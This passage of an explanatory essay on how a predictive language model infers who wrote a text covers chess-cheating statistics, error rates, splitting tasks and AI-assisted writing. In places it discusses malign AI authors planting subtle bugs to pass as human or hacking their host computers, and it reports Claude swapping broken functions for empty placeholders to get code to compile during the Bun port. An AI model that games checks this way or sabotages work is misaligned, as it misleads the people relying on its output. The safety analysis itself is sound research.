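This is the excess over the expected number of matches, measured in standard deviations. When every $p_j$ is one half, the expected number of matches in 100 moves is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player with 55 matches has a $z$ of 1, which is ordinary. If the player keeps matching 55% of the time for 2,500 moves, they will have 1,375 matches against an expected 1,250. The standard deviation is now 25, so $z$ is 5, and an honest player would score that high about once in 3.5 million attempts.

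The moves in a game aren't fully independent, since a player with a plan may find several good moves in a row. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, compares this to flood risk. If 100 homes were far apart, it would be astronomically unlikely for all of them to flood, but one storm could flood them all if they were close together. He finds that the dependence between chess moves is weak, and allows for it by cutting $z$ by 10% to 15%. The chapters of the handbook depend on each other much more than chess moves do.

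### Where the chess federation draws the line

Regan's method was the only one that FIDE, the international chess federation, had approved when it adopted its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024). The method runs three tests, which count matches with the engine's first choice, deal with moves that the engine rates equally highly, and measure how much the player's other moves lose. It combines the results into a single $z$, and FIDE presumes that a player above the threshold cheated unless the player can rebut that presumption.

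| Setting | Threshold for $z$ | How often an honest player would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with no other evidence | 4.25 | 1 in almost 100,000 |
| Over the board, with no other evidence | 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million |
| In support of other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 161 |

The over-the-board threshold is higher because cheating is rarer there. Regan estimates that 1 player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats over the board, against 1 in 50 to 100 online. An honest player reaches a $z$ of 4 about once in 30,000 performances. Regan divides 30,000 by the rarity of cheating, as in the odds formula, and gets odds in favour of cheating of only about 3 to 1 over the board but 300 to 1 online.

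Different kinds of evidence can also be combined. Online platforms record clicks, the timing of moves and switches to another window. Suppose the moves and this other behaviour each give a $z$ of 3.5, which alone would not reach FIDE's online threshold. If the two are independent and equally weighted, the combined score is $(3.5 + 3.5)/\sqrt{2}$, or 4.95.

A total loses some information. Suppose an honest player has a 90% chance of matching the engine in an easy position and a 10% chance in a hard one, so the expected number of matches is 1. The player has an 81% chance of finding only the easy move and a 1% chance of finding only the hard one. Both results give exactly 1 match, so neither adds anything to the score.

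Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test that also uses the order of events. It checks whether a player's accuracy tends to rise just after positions become difficult, as it would if the player consulted an engine only when stuck. In simulations with synthetic players, the test caught cheats whose totals looked like an honest player's. It detected blatant cheating 98% of the time but hardly ever detected subtle cheating. A language model that assigns a probability to each word in turn could in principle detect the same pattern in an essay that is clumsy in its easy passages and superb in its hard ones.

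### Perfect games and long streaks

Without these adjustments, engine matches can make an honest player look guilty. During the 2006 World Championship, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because more than 80% of his moves in one game matched the best engine of the time. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* reports that Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the matching moves were forced. Without those moves, Kramnik's rate was quite normal.

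In 2022 a similar claim about the American grandmaster Hans Niemann spread widely. A video highlighted ten of his games in which 100% of his moves matched an engine, according to a tool called Let's Check. *The Hans Niemann case* (Carta, 2022) points out that half of these games lasted fewer than 32 moves. The tool leaves out opening moves that players know by heart, so a short game may leave very few moves to check. In a perfect game by another grandmaster, Wesley So, only 8 of 28 moves counted.

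Niemann's average score on the tool was 65%. If each move had an independent 65% chance of matching, a game with 8 counted moves would be perfect about 1 time in 31, and a game with 30 about 1 time in 400,000. Niemann had played more than 400 games in three years, so one would expect a few perfect short games. The 100% figure therefore means little without the number of moves counted.

The tool also has the flaw of counting a move as a match if any of several engines chose it. In ChessBase's *Let's Check* (2022), Albert Silver raised the score of a Garry Kasparov game that had scored 90% by trying more engines until one agreed with a move the others had rejected. He also found several perfect games among roughly 150 from 1999 and 2000, including some by Kasparov and Kramnik. ChessBase, which makes the tool, warns that a high score is no sign of cheating and that only a low score is informative,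 because it is evidence against engine use.

None of this proves that Niemann never cheated. Regan found that Niemann's play was within the expected range for his rating, but TIME reports that Regan was not exonerating him.

It is easy to make the same error about long winning streaks. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best online chess players, once won 45 of 46 games on Chess.com and drew the other. At the site's request and without payment, the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal examined his record. In *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2024), Rosenthal estimates the probability of that result in those particular games at about 1 in 830. But Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site, enough for 1,248 separate stretches of 46. The chance that at least one of them would include a result that improbable is about 78%.

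Nakamura's least likely streak had a probability of 1 in 11,571. Judging the streak by that number alone would have been a mistake, because there were many stretches of games to choose from. Rosenthal simulated the whole record 100 times, and 43 of the simulations contained an even less likely streak. He also checked whether a good result made the next one more likely and found almost no connection, so it was reasonable to multiply the probabilities of these separate games.

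Kramnik has since become known for publishing statistics about other players. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises a complaint against him by the federation's Fair Play Commission. The commission's experts found Nakamura's streaks consistent with normal human play and considered accuracy figures and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. Kramnik replied that his evidence is reliable and that publishing accurate statistics is not an accusation.

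A user who picks the most impressive page from a long document makes the same choice as Nakamura's critics. The best of 1,000 pages will look exceptional even if an ordinary author wrote them all, so a predictor given only that page has stronger evidence of an AI author than one given all 1,000.

### Expert answers in every field

A document can also be too broad for one person to write. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would be of little help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions whose flaws they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled non-experts, who spent more than half an hour on average with full access to the web, got 34%, compared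 with 25% for guessing.

Suppose a chemist takes a test with 50 such questions from each of the three fields, and does no better in biology and physics than these non-experts did. The chemist should get about 33 of the chemistry questions and 34 of the other 100 right, for a total of 67, with a standard deviation of about 6. A score of 98, which is the expert rate of 65% in all three fields, would be more than five standard deviations too high, enough to cross FIDE's over-the-board threshold. Yet no single answer would be better than an expert's, and the chemistry score would be normal for a chemist.

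As with the handbook, the true probability is higher than the calculation implies, because some people know two sciences well and a few may know all three. But if the work required a few more unrelated specialisms, nobody should know them all, as with the proof that drew on four distant fields.

An institution with specialists in each subject can give expert answers in all of them, and so can an AI system trained on text from every field. GPT-4 scored only 39% on the hardest GPQA questions when the benchmark came out, but later models have improved substantially. When expert answers in every field appear under one person's name, the predictor therefore has to infer whether they came from an extremely rare person, an unnamed institution, or an AI.

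Whether one person could plausibly have written a set of correct answers depends partly on whether they chose the questions. A forum member who answers only chemistry questions can have a flawless record, and someone who answers in ten fields may have picked the one question in each whose answer they happened to know. This explanation doesn't apply if the user's prompt supplies the questions. The user can make a human source more believable by asking for an edited volume with a different specialist for each chapter, which also describes more accurately how people produce work of this breadth.

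### What happens when a user splits the task

A user who wants the 100-chapter handbook could request each chapter in a separate run, with a prompt that doesn't mention the others. The predictor then has to produce only one good chapter at a time, which most authors could write.

Suppose the odds that a malign AI is the author start at 1 to 10,000, and that such an AI would write every chapter well. Requesting one good chapter only moves the odds to about 1 to 9,000. If the user pastes 99 finished chapters into the prompt and asks for the last, the predictor is conditioned on nearly the whole handbook, and the odds rise to about 1 to 91. If there were no strong human authors, the odds would be more than 3 to 1 in favour of the AI. Feeding the results back therefore gives the predictor the implausible whole, even though each run produced an unremarkable chapter.

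Hubinger and colleagues prefer separate runs because this improbability compounds when runs are chained. In a chain, the model may also recognise its own writing. If it then predicts what it would write next, any continuation counts as a correct prediction, and nothing keeps the text close to what a person would produce. They think this could happen because detecting generated text is probably easier than generating undetectable text.

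Even a single long answer is a chain of this kind, since the model adds each word to the prompt before predicting the next. A possible example is the essay in which GPT-3.5 named an AI as the writer when the question came at the end, but Sophia when it came at the top. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have classified its own text as the sort an AI would write, or that a line about authorship may be more typical of AI texts when it comes at the end.

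Chapters written in parallel runs will use different names for the same function because each is written without access to the others, and somebody has to reconcile them. A compromise is to give every run the same short style guide, which carries far less evidence about the author than 99 finished chapters do. Deciding where to divide a research problem may also be difficult, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the predictor for promising ways to do it.

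### The risk over many runs

Splitting also means more runs, and each is another chance to get a malign author. If every run has an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad sample in 1,000 runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If the runs are fully correlated, because the predictor has already settled whether malign AIs exist, it stays at 0.1%.

The truth could lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor considers malign AIs fairly common, so that each run has a 1% risk, and a 90% chance that it considers them nonexistent. The risk of a single run is still 0.1%, but it grows differently:

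| Number of runs | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |

Splitting therefore isn't always safer than asking for everything at once. With starting odds of 1 to 10,000, requesting the handbook's 100 chapters in independent runs carries a total risk of about 1.1%, and so does requesting the whole handbook in one run, because a strong author could have written it. For a handbook of 1,000 chapters, separate runs carry a total risk of about 10%, compared with less than 3% for a single request. Splitting is much more valuable when hardly anyone could do the whole task, as in the earlier example of three research stages that each had a 1 in 100 chance.

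Hubinger and colleagues mention that asking each question several times and taking the majority answer can reduce the risk from many runs. With three independent runs per question and a risk of 0.1% each, malign authors would produce most of the answers on about 3 questions in a million. Over 1,000 questions, the chance of a malign majority on at least one is about 0.3%. Voting doesn't reduce the risk if the runs are fully correlated, and it requires answers short enough to compare.

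The method also takes 3,000 runs instead of 1,000, which raises the chance of at least one malign sample to 95%. It is safe only if malign samples can't do harm before they are outvoted. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is guaranteed, because the model might predict that a malign AI would try to hack the computers it was running on.

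## Absence of errors

Work can also seem inhuman because it contains no mistakes. Turing considered this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes an imitation game where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the machine's "deadly accuracy" on arithmetic problems would give it away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

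Earlier in the paper, Turing gives a sample exchange in which the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the answer comes back as 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and someone who forgot to carry a 1 into the hundreds column would get 105621. Turing never mentions the mistake, so it may be part of the disguise or his own slip. But he remarks that a faulty machine would probably make an unsuitable kind of mistake, so the kind of errors, as well as their number, can identify an author.

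### Clean on the surface and correct underneath

Surface correctness means that the spelling, grammar and formatting are right. Substantive correctness means that a proof has no wrong step, a program has no bug and every citation supports its claim. People routinely achieve surface correctness, mostly by editing.

People make a lot of slips when they don't edit. In the typing experiment in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), volunteers could not correct their mistakes, and 3.9% of their keystrokes were wrong. About 65% of their sentences contained an error. At that keystroke error rate, if slips were independent, only about 1 in 2,900 messages of 200 characters would be error-free. But if the writer or the phone caught 95% of the slips, about 68% of such messages would be error-free. An error-free chat message is therefore quite ordinary, and an error-free page in a printed book is even more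 so, because a copy-editor and a proofreader have usually checked it.

Substantive errors survive editing much more often. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes an automated check of more than 65,000 mathematics papers from a preprint website. The check found errors in 6.1% of the papers on category theory and 11.4% of those on dynamical systems. Seven of the flawed papers were by Leonhard Euler, and others were by Fields medallists and by Rivin himself. These rates depend on the checker's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sound papers, most of the category theory papers it flagged would be false alarms.

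*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a much worse result for AI papers. Its GPT-5-based checker found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. If the mistakes were spread at random, only about 0.9% of the papers would have none. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes are likely to cluster in careless papers. The checker also counted typos in equations, which helps explain why the two studies' results differ so much.

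Peer review doesn't remove these errors reliably. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. A paper may have no known errors only because nobody has checked it closely, so the published papers used to train a predictor will include many that look flawless but contain errors.

### The Space Shuttle's software

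The best-known example of people coming close to zero defects is the software that flew the Space Shuttle. Charles Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and that the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. Fishman calls the software bug-free, but his own figures contradict this, and they can only include errors that somebody had found. Still, he estimates that a comparable commercial program would have 5,000 errors, or about 12 per thousand lines.

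This took 260 people. C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff*, a summary of Fishman's article, gives the length of the group's specifications as more than 40,000 pages and its budget as $35 million a year. That is about $83 a year for every line of code. An earlier review by the National Academies put the total cost of developing and assuring the software at about $100 million a year, including $3.2 million for independent checks. The group also had plenty of time, since the Shuttle had been flying for 15 years when Fishman wrote his article.

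NASA did not rely on the code being perfect. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes four computers that ran identical copies of the program and compared results every 3 to 4 milliseconds. Identical copies have identical bugs, so this mainly protected against hardware failures. NASA also had a backup system in case the main software failed, but no flight had ever needed it.

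So humans can produce a nearly flawless program of this size. It is believable from an organisation with hundreds of staff, a generous budget and 40,000 pages of specifications, but would be very surprising from one programmer working over a weekend.

### What a bug in the prompt does to the prediction

A mistake in a prompt is evidence about its author. If a program has a loop that stops one step too early, its author was more likely hurried than careful, and a good predictor should expect more bugs in the rest of the program. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a machine doesn't work as designed, from errors of conclusion, where it works as designed but produces something false. A predictor that writes a bug because the most likely author would have written one makes only an error of conclusion.

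Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested whether buggy code in the prompt would make Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on Python code, write worse code. They wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex 158 problems to solve, each preceded by three other problems with either correct or subtly buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

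The three examples were always solutions to other problems, so Codex could not simply copy a wrong answer. It must have carried over something more general, such as the author's carelessness. Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts made Codex's output worse because they were so unusual. They thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex's training data contained a lot of poor code and they had chosen common bugs.

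*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models wrote more correct code even after buggy examples, and that the gap grew because they improved more after clean ones. One would expect this if a larger model is better both at programming and at predicting which authors write bugs.

The Codex paper shows its pass rates only in charts, but the later *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gives figures for a related test. Four small models had to complete a function from its first part. They succeeded 41.1% to 54.9% of the time when that part was sound, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. This large drop is weaker evidence of author inference than the Codex result, because the models often continued as if the bug were not there, which makes the finished function fail whatever the model has inferred about its author.

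### Newer models

The closest recent test to the Codex experiment uses arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up a word's number in a list at each turn and adding it. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on the hundredth update. The largest models were nearly perfect with an error-free history. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, and making the model larger did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

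The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers may make it less likely to continue whatever pattern is in its context. Alternatively, the models may not have used their earlier answers, since their reasoning didn't refer to them.

Reasoning models can still do worse on a problem after seeing an incorrect draft solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models such a draft and told them to check it before writing their own solution. On 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not eliminate the drop, and in a number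 puzzle their new solutions still resembled the draft in structure.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the conversation already contained a wrong answer. An incorrect draft can mislead a reader who has no opinion about its author, and a person who has just read a wrong solution may find it hard to think of a different one. Models may therefore repeat an error because the draft suggests it, and neither experiment can separate this effect from the effect of what the model infers about the author.

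Models may also have memorized particular bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete lines that had once contained a bug in real programs. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs exactly matched the historical ones, although the prompt stopped just before the buggy line. Memorization of the original program explains these matches better than a guess about its author's ability.

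None of these experiments repeats the Codex test by giving a newer model buggy solutions to unrelated problems. The Qwen3 results suggest that training a model to reason may weaken the effect, but they come from one family of models doing simple sums.

### From a clean context to an expert, and then to an AI

There is also some evidence that a clean context improves the output. Codex wrote better code when given three correct examples than when given none. The examples may have helped by implying a careful author, but they also showed the model what a good solution looks like.

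Chess provides clearer evidence that a predictor estimates an author's ability. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model to predict the next character in records of games. The model learned to estimate the players' skill, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. Karvonen then found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to skill. Pushing the state in that direction raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. So a predictor can play below its ability because it estimates that the player is weaker, and changing that estimate can improve its play.

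The effect of weaker cues in ordinary conversation is less clear. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that chat models' replies tended to match the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt, but that the prompt's fluency had little effect on the reply's surface form. Since the user and the chatbot are different authors, the matching may be politeness learned in training rather than an estimate of who is writing.

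The further step from an expert author to an AI author is an inference from the odds formula, and none of these experiments tests it. Suppose 90% of the documents on a website come from ordinary authors, 9.9% from experts and 0.1% from AI systems, and each page is free of errors 50% of the time if an ordinary author wrote it, 95% if an expert did and 99% if an AI did. After 10 clean pages, the author is an expert with 97% probability and an AI with 1.5%. After 100 clean pages, the probability of an AI is 38%, and after 200 it is 97%.

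The shift from ordinary author to expert happens quickly because experts make far fewer errors. The shift from expert to AI is slow because an AI is only slightly more reliable than an expert. It might not happen at all if some experts, like the Shuttle group or the handbook's strong authors, almost never make a mistake.

### AI systems make mistakes too

The example assumes that AI systems make fewer mistakes than experts, which is often false. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that all models produce buggy code to some extent, and some of OpenAI's AI-written mathematics manuscripts contained errors. If an AI is more likely than an expert to make a mistake in some kind of work, a flawless piece of that work is evidence that an expert produced it.

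The kind of mistake may be more informative. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews research on code smells, which are signs of poor design, such as needless repetition, in code that may still work. One study in the review compared Java code from four AI models with professional solutions and found more smells in every model's code, with a larger gap on harder tasks. Another found that AI code tended to be "shorter yet more complicated".

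But these differences do not reliably distinguish AI code from human code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that the strongest smells in human code were also the most common in AI code. The tools that detect smells come from research on human programs, so they could miss a fault that only AI systems produce. According to the survey of bugs, the types of bugs can also change a lot as models develop, so a predictor trained on an older model's mistakes may not recognise a newer model's.

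An AI trying to pass as a person can add its own mistakes, as Turing suggested. Adding a few typos has no downside for it, but a wrong step usually ruins a proof, so an honest AI would gain little from adding one. A malign AI might add a subtle bug to a program both to make the program look more human and because the bug could do damage. Mistakes are therefore only weak evidence against a malign AI author, the kind users most need to avoid.

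Users could likewise put mistakes into a prompt to make a human author more likely. The Codex result suggests this is risky, since a predictor that infers a careless human author may produce careless work. Typos would probably do less harm than bugs, but they would be weak evidence of a human author because they are so easy to add.

### How much a clean document can show

The absence of errors changes the author odds by the ratio of two probabilities, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The change therefore has an upper limit:

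$$\frac{P(\text{no errors} \mid A)}{P(\text{no errors} \mid H)} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{no errors} \mid H)}$$

If half of all human documents of some type contain no errors, finding none in a document can at most double the odds that an AI wrote it. The table applies this limit to the error rates above. Every figure except the one for the category theory paper is based on the assumption that errors occur at random.

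| Document | Share of human examples with no errors | Largest possible increase in the odds of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200-character message, no corrections | 0.035% | 2,900 times |
| The same message, 95% of slips corrected | 68% | 1.5 times |
| 50 lines of commercial code | 55% | 1.8 times |
| Category theory paper | 94% | 1.1 times |
| AI conference paper | 0.9% | 110 times |

The factor of 110 is probably far too high, because mistakes cluster and an AI would not write a perfect paper every time. If an AI wrote a perfect paper 1 time in 10, the factor would be 11. Even a factor of 110 would only raise the odds of a malign AI from 1:10,000 to about 1:90.

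A lack of errors is, by itself, strong evidence of AI authorship only when people very rarely achieve it and AI systems often do. A long program that ran without errors on the first attempt might be such evidence, if the model's input showed that it was the first attempt. A finished document usually doesn't show how many errors its author has already fixed.

When a tool rejects every document with a certain kind of error, the absence of that error in an accepted document is no evidence about its author. Any proof that Lean accepts has no invalid steps, whether a person or an AI wrote it, although it may prove a different statement from the one its author intended.

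## Human work done with AI help

Much current writing is AI-assisted work, meaning output issued under a human name to which an AI system contributed text, code, ideas or checking. It doesn't fit either of the explanations for a document considered so far, a human author or an AI author. A user who wants a predictor to assume only human authors has to decide whether such work counts.

### Three tests of authorship

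The simplest test of whether work counts as human is whose name is on it. A stricter test is who made the decisions, such as what to argue, which design to use and when to stop. A third is whether the person could have done the work unaided. These tests often give different results today, though they would nearly always give the same result for a letter from 1950.

| Work | Name | Decisions | Could the person do it unaided? |
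|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist has a chatbot correct her grammar | Biologist | Biologist | Yes |
| A student hands in a chatbot's essay unread | Student | Chatbot | Probably |
| An amateur posts a chatbot's proof of an open problem | Amateur | Mostly the chatbot | No |

Someone can easily publish work under another person's name. McCray's *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?* retells a 1953 story by Roald Dahl in which the inventor of a story-writing machine pays authors to stop writing and let him use their names.

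Which test to use depends on the purpose. A predictor usually sees only the name on the work. The max human standard is about ability, although Hubinger and colleagues also allow for "(augmented) humans". For safety, who decided the content matters most, because a malign AI can do harm only through content it gets to choose.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner created the JavaScript program Bun and wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days using about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each workflow was a loop that assigned tasks to copies of Claude, with about 64 copies running at peak.

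Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner was using an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had reasons to present the port favourably. But the port is in use. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. One copy of Claude then translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. Sumner tried this loop on three files before running it on all 1,448. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and none of the resulting code compiled. Most of the remaining time went to fixing compiler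 errors and failing tests.

The port is Sumner's under the name test, since he writes that he "rewrote Bun in Rust". He also makes clear throughout that Claude produced the code.

Sumner and Claude each made some of the decisions. Sumner chose to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, the two decisions he considers big. He also stepped in when the process went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing broken functions with empty placeholders, so he told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He confirmed that the tests were really running and decided when to merge the new code.

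But Claude chose nearly all the individual lines, and Sumner can't have checked them all. The port added just over a million lines, so to read them in 11 days he would have had to read about 96 lines a minute for 16 hours a day. He says he read a lot of the code himself and otherwise checked that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching mistakes.

The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig runs the step in every version of the program, but Rust's equivalent removes the whole line from the released version, so the step silently stopped happening. The bug got past the reviewing copies and a test suite that makes more than a million checks. A deliberate bug probably could too. A person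 can therefore make all the big decisions and still pass on a flaw that an AI put there.

Whether Sumner could have done the port unaided depends on the deadline. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That much work is comfortably within max human, but it is about 100 times the working time one person has in 11 days. He adds, "We never would've done that", because it would have meant a year without fixing bugs or adding features. So even with a generous deadline, a predictor should give a low probability to people porting Bun by hand.

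### How much text and code involves AI

Some of the best estimates of AI-assisted writing are for biomedical papers. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined about 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They used a list of 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became unusually common after ChatGPT came out. The list comes from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Kobak and others.

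Let $h$ be the share of papers that would contain at least one word from some chosen set if nobody used a language model, which Holzwarth and her co-authors extrapolate from 2018 to 2022. Let $q$ be the share that actually do. If a share $\beta$ of papers had AI help, and every one of those contained a word from the set, then

$$q = (1-\beta)h + \beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{q-h}{1-h}$$

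The formula gives a minimum because the true share is higher if some assisted papers contain none of the words. The word "these" was expected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%, so at least 25% of abstracts had AI help. Larger sets of words give higher minimums, and the researchers use the highest one that is statistically stable. In simulations, this estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true share.

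| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

Earlier estimates were much lower. Studies that simply subtracted $h$ from $q$, as Kobak's earlier one did, put the share for 2024 at 12% to 16%. Other researchers, including Liang and colleagues, had language models generate text and estimated what mixture of human and AI text would produce the observed word frequencies. Their estimates depend heavily on the choice of model and prompt. For the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's group got 18% and another group got 35%.

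The new method could also be inaccurate, because people may pick up words that chatbots often use from reading, or avoid those words so as not to sound like a chatbot. But its results are consistent with a publisher's survey in mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

The 89% includes any paper with some AI wording, even a single polished paragraph. In random 255-word samples from December 2025, the researchers found signs of AI help in 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections.

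AI text is less common on the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web. They combined two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when nearly every positive result had to be false. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses. The archive's latest snapshot includes old pages, so the share among new pages is probably higher.

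Most available figures for code come from companies themselves. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A count like this includes routine completions as well as whole programs, and is weak evidence of who made the decisions. The share of AI-written code can also change quickly. About a fifth of Bun's code was in C++, and Claude rewrote most of the rest in under two weeks.

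### Measuring the degree of editing

All these shares depend on where one draws the line between editing and writing. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score how much an AI has changed a text. They report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 94.7% for two categories and 90.4% for three. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies texts that score below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated and anything between as edited.

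*MixDetect* (2026) scores AI editing by multiplying its scope, or how much of the text the AI changed, by its intensity. This overall score can hide large differences. An AI that completely rewrites a fifth of a report and one that lightly edits every sentence could both score 0.2. The rewritten fifth might contain the report's main argument, so *MixDetect* also scores each word.

Detectors agree least about mixed text. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI detectors, that AI wrote about 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted there:

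| Detector | Fully AI | AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows how much AI contributed to each of these reviews. Both detectors flag AI involvement in more than half of them, but one detector's count of fully AI-written reviews is almost five times the other's.

A detector that examines only wording can't apply the decision test. If one reviewer dictates detailed criticisms for a chatbot to write up, and another asks a chatbot for criticisms and rewords them by hand, the detector could label the first review AI and the second human, although only the first reviewer did the thinking. The detector in *Sem-Detect* examines meaning, which may help with cases like these.

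### What this means for a predictor

This raises the prior for AI authorship. If a predictor knows only that a page is from the web of August 2026, the odds that an AI wrote or edited part of it are about 1 to 3, or about 1 to 8 if the page is on one of the best-connected sites. In 2019 the odds were close to zero everywhere. Nearly all of this AI involvement comes from ordinary chatbots, so the odds that a malign AI was involved are much lower.

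The other consequence is that a predicted human may hand over text from an AI. Suppose half of all programmers work with AI, and a good one could port a program like Bun in 11 days 1 time in 10 with AI help but only 1 time in 100,000 without. If somebody finishes, the odds that they had help are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{1/10}{1/100{,}000} = 10{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

Even if only 1% of programmers used AI, the odds would still be about 100 to 1 that a very hard program was written with AI help. So a user who insists on a human author and then asks for something very hard is mostly selecting people who used AI, and the predictor has to predict what the AI would have written.

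The person in the prediction may not change AI-generated text much. In an experiment reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers changed about 63 fewer characters when revising AI-generated abstracts than when revising human-written ones. When they didn't know the source, they judged the AI-generated abstracts closer to ready for submission.

Predicting human work done with AI help may be harmless if the assistant is an ordinary chatbot. But the assistant may itself be a predictor, perhaps even the same model, and distinguishing human authors from malign ones doesn't address the problem this causes. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor that accounts for its own influence could choose self-fulfilling predictions. For example, it might forecast a fall in a share price because reading the forecast would lead people to sell. They conclude that the predicted world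 should probably contain no powerful AI, which is a stricter requirement than having no malign AI.

### Setting the scene earlier

The easiest way to get unassisted human work from a predictive model is to request work dated before AI writing tools were common. A paper dated 2018 almost certainly contains no chatbot text, and a hidden superintelligence is less plausible in 2018 than today.

The date has to be early enough for the whole project. If a user describes a five-year project that starts in 2019, it finishes in 2024, when about half of biomedical papers had AI help. To finish before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the project would have to start by late 2017.

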